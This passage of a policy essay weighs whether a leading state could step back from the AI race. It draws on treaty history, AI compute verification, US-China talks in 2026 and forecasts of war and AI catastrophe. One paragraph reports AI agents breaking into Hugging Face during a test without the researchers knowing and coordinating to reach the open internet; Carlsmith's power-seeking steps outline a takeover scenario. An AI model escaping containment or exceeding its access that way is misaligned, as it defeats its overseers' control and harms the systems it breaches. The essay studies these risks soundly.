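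Japan's rulers cut off most contact with Europe to keep out a danger they recognized. Between 1633 and 1639 the Tokugawa shogunate forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries it blamed for unrest. After 1641 the only Europeans it admitted were Dutch traders on a small island at Nagasaki. The policy lasted until July 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships. Japan had no fleet that could stop him. The shogunate signed a treaty the next March and fell in 1868.

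Seclusion gave Japan 214 years with almost no foreign wars before it was forced to open. The historian Ronald Toby and others think "seclusion" is the wrong word, because Japan kept up trade or diplomacy with China, Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. Local lords kept large stocks of guns, though a country at peace had little use for them. This is evidence against Noel Perrin's argument in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese had deliberately abandoned an advanced weapon. Japan fell behind during this period but later caught up, industrialising after 1868 and defeating Russia in 1905.

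Both countries could stay out because the Europeans were far away and military technology was changing slowly. Neither distance nor slow progress would protect a state that abandoned frontier AI today if Aschenbrenner is right about how fast AI advances. If he is wrong and AI spreads more like electricity, that state could probably catch up, as Japan did.

### What a leading state could do alone

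It's hard to find a case among Oh's 19 endings in which the stronger state simply stopped competing. This gives premise 3 some support, but less than 19 failed attempts would. Leading states have rarely tried to leave a rivalry, so the record contains few successes or failures.

Great-power competition can be stopped. In three of the four cases here, it began to ease when one side took a limited step without a firm promise from the other. Britain accepted arbitration, Nixon called off naval patrols and Gorbachev cut his army. Each country kept the forces it needed to survive. A comparable American step might be to delay one AI training run or publish a limit on the next, while keeping its chips and laboratories. The other side may ignore such a step, especially if it is easy to reverse, as happened with Gorbachev's test ban.

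The United States and China also lack a common enemy. AI could become one, as the Soviet Union was, if both governments came to fear losing control of it more than they feared each other. But nobody can measure that danger as directly as Mao could count the Soviet divisions on his border in 1969. Time is also short. Even the quickest of these changes, from Nixon's first gestures to his visit, took more than two and a half years, and the British one took about eight. Governments that expect superintelligence by 2028 would therefore have to limit it while they were still rivals.

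## Agreements to limit one technology

Two rivals can limit one kind of weapon and stay rivals. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow to restrict their missiles and missile defences, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Cold War went on for almost two more decades. Such a limit requires less of governments than settling their rivalry, since each can keep distrusting the other as long as it can check what the other is doing. Premise 3 is that no such agreement on AI is within reach, and four earlier attempts to limit other weapons help in judging it.

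### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, President Truman's delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would be able to go anywhere, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once the controls were working.

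Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs before controls began. In December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent to go further, which it never got. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days before the vote, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

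Either order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have ended the American monopoly before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Better drafting probably would not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945.

### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

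After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), many of them still under construction. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000 (a ratio of 5:5:3), and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also promised to start no new capital ships for ten years.

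Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American total. Japan accepted 60 percent partly because Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew Japan would settle for less.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, and the governments had to notify one another of each new ship. All five broadly kept to the limits on capital ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, so the navies competed by building 10,000-ton cruisers. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this, and the three largest navies did not agree on a cap until 1930. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than their governments admitted.

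In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed two years later. In November 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size. The treaty had held back a battleship race for about 15 years but had not ended the rivalry that led to war in the Pacific.

### Missile defences, 1972 to 2002

A shield against nuclear missiles can threaten a rival, because a state that could block retaliation could also strike first. The rival's obvious response is to build more missiles, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to stay almost undefended against such missiles. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they cut this to one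 site each. Each country used satellites to check that the other was complying, and both promised not to hide anything from the other's satellites.

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989 and then took the radar down. A single radar would not have given the Soviet Union a working national defence, so Washington could protest for six years without much danger.

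As in the 1920s, the competition shifted to weapons that were not limited. A companion agreement capped missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries put more warheads on each missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended after President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001. He wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea, and Russia was by then too weak to do much in response.

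### Biological weapons, 1969 onwards

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The United States gave up little by doing so. Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Because biological weapons were cheap to make, they would also have helped poor countries more than rich ones.

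Nixon's decision made it easier to agree on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. The United States had in fact stopped under Nixon, but Soviet scientists had no way to check.

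The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force. Negotiators tried for years to add inspections, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories.

### When limits hold

The four cases suggest that a limit is easier to agree on and keep when outsiders can count the weapons, the parties are roughly equal, cheating would bring little gain, and both sides fear the same outcome.

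| Case | Could outsiders count it? | Rough parity? | Gain from cheating | Shared fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Not without inspectors | No | Very large | Weaker than fear of each other |
| Battleships | Yes | Britain and the US only | A few ships | Ruinous cost |
| Missile defences | Yes | Yes, until 1991 | Small | Nuclear war |
| Biological weapons | No | In nuclear weapons | Small | Weak |

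Four famous cases cannot show which of these conditions is essential, and a different selection might suggest others. But the biological weapons case is a reason to be wary of simply counting how many conditions an agreement meets, because the Soviet Union cheated for about two decades even though it gained little from doing so.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a more general explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help the other side plan an attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can reveal cheating without helping an attacker. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added in 2023 that limits are especially hard to negotiate when a technology has many civilian uses and its military versions look the same as its civilian ones. AI fits that description closely, since the same data centre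 can serve both a hospital and an army.

The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliable inspection has to be. Suppose it gains *G* if the cheating goes undetected and loses *L* if it is caught. It expects to lose by cheating once the chance of detection is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). That threshold is 50 percent if the gain and loss are equal, and 90 percent if cheating could bring a decisive advantage worth nine times the loss.

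### What an AI agreement would count

Chips are the part of AI most like the battleships that earlier treaties limited. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory and track them afterwards, if China let them into its chip plants. They would have more trouble with the millions of chips already sold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, and the US government, which was trying to stop them, had no narrower estimate.

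The largest data centres use as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, and Epoch AI already tracks their construction with satellite images and building permits. A small data centre is much easier to hide, because ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with cooling, need about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary industrial buildings use.

A training run, in which a model learns from data, is harder still to see from outside. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the chips used for training look the same as chips running a finished model for customers. Under a scheme the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the company would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the fingerprints, and repeat short stretches of the recorded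 training to see whether the results matched.

Inspectors making random checks of this kind need to examine only a few chips. If 1 percent of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 69 has a 50 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 230 has a 90 percent chance. These sample sizes are enough however many chips the country has, but the checks cover only chips that the inspectors know about.

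Hidden chips become more useful as training methods improve. At 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would need about four years for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest known runs of 2025. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year. After three years at that rate, the same hidden chips could match the 2025 result in less than two months. An agreement that limited only hardware would therefore have to keep lowering its limits, or restrict research as well.

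In 2025, researchers at RAND and elsewhere, led by Mauricio Baker, made the most detailed study of how to verify an agreement to limit AI. They described six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify an agreement by combining these methods, but that many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Both governments would also have to trust the devices, which is difficult if one of the two countries makes the chips.

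Some checks could start sooner. Satellites, power bills, chip sales and interviews with staff would probably expose a forbidden data centre as large as the biggest now in use, but would not reliably detect 10,000 chips in a warehouse or a better training method on someone's laptop. These checks also do little to distinguish training from ordinary use, and companies now make much of their progress by having models practise on problems, which looks a lot like serving customers. A treaty that capped only training would give companies the same reason to move their effort elsewhere that navies had in 1922.

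The United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China, and a treaty that froze the present shares would lock in that 5:1 ratio. Japanese officers resented the 5:3 ratio between American and Japanese capital ships set by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. An equal cap on the size of each training run might be easier for Beijing to accept, though the United States would still have far more chips for running the resulting models.

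### Two proposals for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists. This is some evidence of a shared fear among researchers, though not among governments.

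Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. The statement leaves open who would judge the consensus and how a government would recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it. Its supporters could reply that Baruch's plan failed despite its detail, and that public demand has to come before negotiations. That is a fair defence of publishing the statement, but someone would still have to work out the policy.

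A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a full draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took in 2022, and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing models.

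The low limits address the problem of hidden chips, but they make the treaty very intrusive. Sixteen chips cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rules would cover many universities and small companies. Officials would also have to decide which ideas computer scientists may work on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object to this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect restrictions on who may build AI to fail because the necessary knowledge is widespread and the cost of building it keeps falling. They also fear that concentrating AI in a few approved hands would make society more fragile.

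Their objection is strongest if AI spreads slowly and people have time to adapt. Ordinary fragility is a smaller worry if a secret project could produce an uncontrollable system. MIRI's researchers believe that their treaty would work if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will is missing and that new methods could weaken the limits.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

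In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for slower AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They knew the systems first-hand but could not commit their employers to it. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar appeal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although he had written in January that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

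Evaluators inside American companies could help with a later agreement, though they would not slow China. A government must know what its own companies are training before it can make credible promises about it to another government. Companies would find it much harder to coordinate the pace of development on their own, because any of them could gain by moving faster than agreed and American competition law may forbid such coordination.

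President Trump refused to slow down AI development. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports his declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He opposed a slowdown at home on the grounds that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. A matching Chinese limit would remove that objection, but he would still dislike international rules.

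### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade on the weekend before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This was the two countries' first AI dialogue of Trump's second term. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it their first ever, but the Biden administration had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

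After Xi's visit ended on 25 September, both governments published what they had agreed. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". In it, the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and provides for "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

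The two governments describe the same commitments but differ on terminology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement is harmless in itself, but it shows that the two governments can describe the same conversation differently.

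Neither text limits what anyone may build, and the American one does not define an incident. In a post that Stan quotes, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

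A government that reports an accident also reveals something about its systems. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for about two days, by which time Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. An international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents followed within five months. AI accidents may leave no evidence that other countries can detect, so a channel for reporting them would depend more on each side's willingness to disclose them.

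Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Reports of the trip describe a conversation between the leaders but no separate session of the Dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the exchange scheduled for that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

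The new commitment would go further than the November 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments put the 2024 commitment in their written summaries, while VOA notes that no written statement after Shenzhen included the new one. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants AI to remain under human control, a broader aim that commits neither army to anything. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

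It would be hard to monitor in any case, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in the same VOA report that commanders could come to rely on these recommendations under wartime pressure.

On 20 November, after spending the autumn rejecting controls, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date.

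### A first step, or close to the limit

Optimists can point to 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed in June to install a hotline and in August signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that she did not expect a breakthrough in November, but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The channel could also create the shared fear that has been missing, if each side tells the other about systems that escaped control.

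Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, is more doubtful. According to VOA, he thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to keep competing. He does see some value in talks to build confidence and understand the risks.

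Contacts between China and the United States have often broken down when they were needed. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The chip dispute continued through the latest talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures.

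*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the South African research programme ISS African Futures, treats the narrow gap that worries McGuire as good news. It argues that parity is probably necessary for governing AI, since any global rules would need the support of both superpowers. Its evidence is that nuclear weapons were used only while one state had them, and that the superpowers built a system of controls once they were evenly matched. It puts the AI gap at seven months, or a 2.7 percent difference in model performance, and considers that close to parity.

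The nuclear history fits this argument only in part. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but the prospect that some Soviet weapons would get through restrained it. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968, both before the Soviet Union had fully caught up. The ABM Treaty is a better example, since the two sides were about equal by 1972 and neither expected to pull far ahead soon. Equality probably helps most when both sides expect it to last. American and Chinese leaders don't expect equality in AI to last, which is why McGuire can draw the opposite conclusion from the same seven months.

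If parity does help, American chip controls have a drawback that their supporters seldom consider. They widen the gap in computing power, which gives Beijing more reason to see any limit as a trap, much as Stalin saw Baruch's plan. But the controls may also give Washington something to trade. Hughes could offer to scrap 30 ships because the United States had them or was building them, and an American president could offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections. Trump seems to be moving the other way. He said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling it none.

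The evidence up to late November 2026 fits McGuire's reading better. Three summits in a year produced a channel with no definition of an incident, an unwritten understanding about armies, and a promise of guardrails, none of which would delay a training run. But the claim that no agreement is possible is also too strong, because the two governments have barely tried to negotiate a limit. Either government could start with Triolo's first requirement by making its own companies report serious incidents, which doesn't require trusting the other side. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

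## How the risk of war compares with the risk of AI catastrophe

How much a government should give up for a limit on AI depends on how dangerous AI is compared with the alternatives. Premise 4 of the argument for staying in the competition is that war between great powers, or domination by a rival, is at least as dangerous as AI. Checking this for war means comparing how likely a war and an AI catastrophe each are by a given date, how many people each would kill, and whether the survivors could recover.

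Researchers use the word "catastrophe" for very different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between recoverable disasters, permanent collapse of civilisation, permanent loss of human influence, and extinction. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population, but by 1960 most of the countries it had ruined were richer than before the war. A nuclear war that left three billion people alive would be the worst event in history, but about as many people would survive as were alive in 1960.

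### How often great powers fight

Over the past few centuries, great powers have fought each other about twice a century. None have done so since 1945, unless one counts China and the United States in Korea. If these wars come at random, once every 50 years on average, the chance of 80 years without one is e^(−80/50). That is about 20 percent, so the peace since 1945 could easily be luck.

The 80 years of peace are still some evidence that the rate of great-power war has fallen. If it had fallen to one war every 200 years, the chance of 80 peaceful years would be 67 percent. Someone who started out thinking the old and new rates equally likely should now be 77 percent confident in the lower one, and would put the chance of a great-power war between now and 2100 at about 42 percent.

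In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the long peace against data on 95 interstate wars of every size from 1823 to 2003. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) describes the same data. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the timing looked random. The wars' sizes followed a power law, in which a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset gives the example that if people's heights followed a power law with the same average as today, most Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A long run of small wars is therefore poor evidence of whether a huge one is coming.

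Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Large wars began once every 6.2 years until 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the years in which wars began and drew each war's size at random from the whole record. Sixty-two percent of these simulated histories included a period at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. The postwar pattern would have to last about another 100 years to be distinguishable from chance. If nothing has changed, there is a 43 percent chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

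A test that needs another century of data would fail to detect even a large improvement. Clauset acknowledges this and concludes only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic.

### Whether war has declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of almost every kind has declined, and that trade, democracy and changing attitudes help explain the peace among great powers. Much of his evidence is deaths as a share of population. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes a war in Yemen would kill more people if Canada's population doubled. Because world population has grown so much, this method almost always shows a decline. Pinker's measure is right for estimating a person's chance of dying in a war, but not for a government that wants to know how often to expect one.

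Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, answered Pinker in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured war in several ways and found no evidence of a long-term decline in any of them, according to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University. He also found that small wars are as likely as ever to become very large ones. He calculated that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 percent chance that a war in the next 100 years will cause battle deaths exceeding 1 percent of the world's population. Today that would mean about 82 million battle deaths, five times as many as in the Second World War.

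Other statisticians have found a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that date it to around 1950 or 1965. But one of those studies also found possible dates in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994, and researchers who can choose the date after looking at the data are likely to find a quiet period somewhere. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes Henry Buckle, a Victorian historian who mistook nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War for a sign that war was becoming less frequent, and who published this 57 years before the First World War began.

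The 80 years without a great-power war are evidence for the lower rate in the example above, because a peace that long is more than three times as likely at that rate as at the higher one. The same review reports Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb's view that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically, which goes too far for great-power wars. In *How likely is World War III?* (2022), Stephen Clare, who researches great-power conflict, made a similar point against Braumoeller, whose constant-risk model gives only a 21 percent chance of such a long peace. Clare added that nuclear weapons have made war between great powers more destructive and that trade has made peace more profitable.

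Clare estimated about a 10 percent chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War before 2100. Clauset's constant-risk model would give nearly 40 percent for the same period. Clare has since estimated a 30 to 40 percent chance of direct conflict between great powers before 2050, so he apparently expects most such conflicts to stay limited. That assumption is optimistic, because nuclear weapons probably make great-power wars rarer but could also make the next one far larger than any in Clauset's data.

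*The polls predict war within five years, but that is not likely* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) cites polls in which 46 percent of Americans and 40 percent of Germans said a world war was likely within five years. The column calls these fears premature. If great-power wars happen once every 50 years on average, the chance of one starting in any five-year period is about 10 percent, and not every such war would become a world war.

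### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The highest estimates come from studies of nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill about 360 million people directly and more than five billion through famine, and that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and do little to replace lost crops.

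In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, disputed an earlier version of the India–Pakistan case. In their simulation of 100 small bombs, most of the soot stayed too low to cool the climate for long. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn. The cooling depends on how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and nobody can test either model on a real city.

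The outcome of this dispute determines whether a nuclear war would count as a catastrophe in the forecasts below, which set the threshold at the death of 10 percent of humanity. The 360 million direct deaths are only about 4 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how to predict rare events, reports in a post on nuclear risk that some forecasters expected a catastrophic winter even from a small exchange, while others doubted that a global war would cause one. Some also distrusted the research because many of the scientists behind it campaign for arms control. But one team pointed out that these scientists might have become campaigners because their results frightened them.

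Extinction is much harder to reach, because most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and people also live on remote islands and in the Arctic. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) discusses Clare's estimate that the chance of an extinction-level war this century is just under 1 percent. He assumed that wars will keep breaking out about once every two years, and he extended the historical pattern of war sizes up to a war that kills everyone. Such a war would have nearly 500 times the battle deaths of the largest war on record, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

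### What AI researchers expect

No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no historical rate on which to base an estimate. Most people cite surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

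AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median estimate of the risk had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that there isn't one here.

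The sample is also a weakness. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10 percent of recipients replied. Across three versions of the extinction question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave a risk of at least 10 percent. That is about 760 people, or 4 percent of those invited, so the 51 percent figure holds for the whole group only if those who did not answer have similar views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions were written from a doomer's perspective (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how sound its method is because of misunderstandings.

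The surveys could also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. The latest one probably also included too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. Results can vary greatly with who answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the average answer was 50.5 percent.

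Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

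The survey has some bearing on the other half of premise 4, domination by a rival. Around 70 percent of respondents said AI-assisted population control by authoritarian governments was a reason for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a very powerful AI system with badly set goals. But people can worry more about one danger because it is more likely, even if they don't think it is worse, and the question did not name a government.

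In an earlier survey, about a third of researchers wanted faster development over the following five years and another third wanted it slower. In a newer survey, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may have shifted during 2026, but the surveys asked different questions, so comparing their results doesn't show whether it did.

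### Reasoning without a base rate

One way to estimate the chance of something unprecedented is to break it into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in 2021 for a disaster by 2070, giving each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, act strategically and outperform people at important tasks (65 percent).
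- There are strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65 percent).
- They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
- This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

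The first four steps together have a probability of about 14 percent, and all six about 5 percent. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the probability of all six to 12 percent. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent. The method makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but each probability is still a judgement.

The events of 2026 are evidence about some of these steps. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article recounts how OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The incident weakens the claim that AI systems won't pursue aims their makers did not intend. But it killed nobody, and taking permanent control over humanity would require far greater abilities than the break-in did.

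The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). His figure shows how worried a well-informed person is but does not measure the danger.

Nuclear forecasts have a better foundation than AI forecasts, but the historical record alone rules out very little. When forecasters made them in 2022, nuclear weapons had not killed a tenth of humanity in the previous 77 years. By a common statistical rule, zero events in 77 years are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 3/77, or about 4 percent. At that rate, a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95 percent likely. Forecasters also have to judge near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis,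 and one team wrote that the choice of base rate could change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### One tournament, two dangers

The best direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had predicted events up to about two years ahead with unusual accuracy. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning, and could win money for persuading others and for predicting what other participants would say.

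A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar and the Institute report the AI forecasts, and the Institute's post on nuclear risk gives the rest. The table shows each group's median:

| | Nuclear, by 2030 | AI, by 2030 | Nuclear, by 2100 | AI, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.01% | 4% | 2.13% |
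| Catastrophe: domain experts | 1% | 0.35% | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: domain experts | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters and the experts both thought that a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2030, and that AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100. But the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, while the experts thought AI was more likely to cause one.

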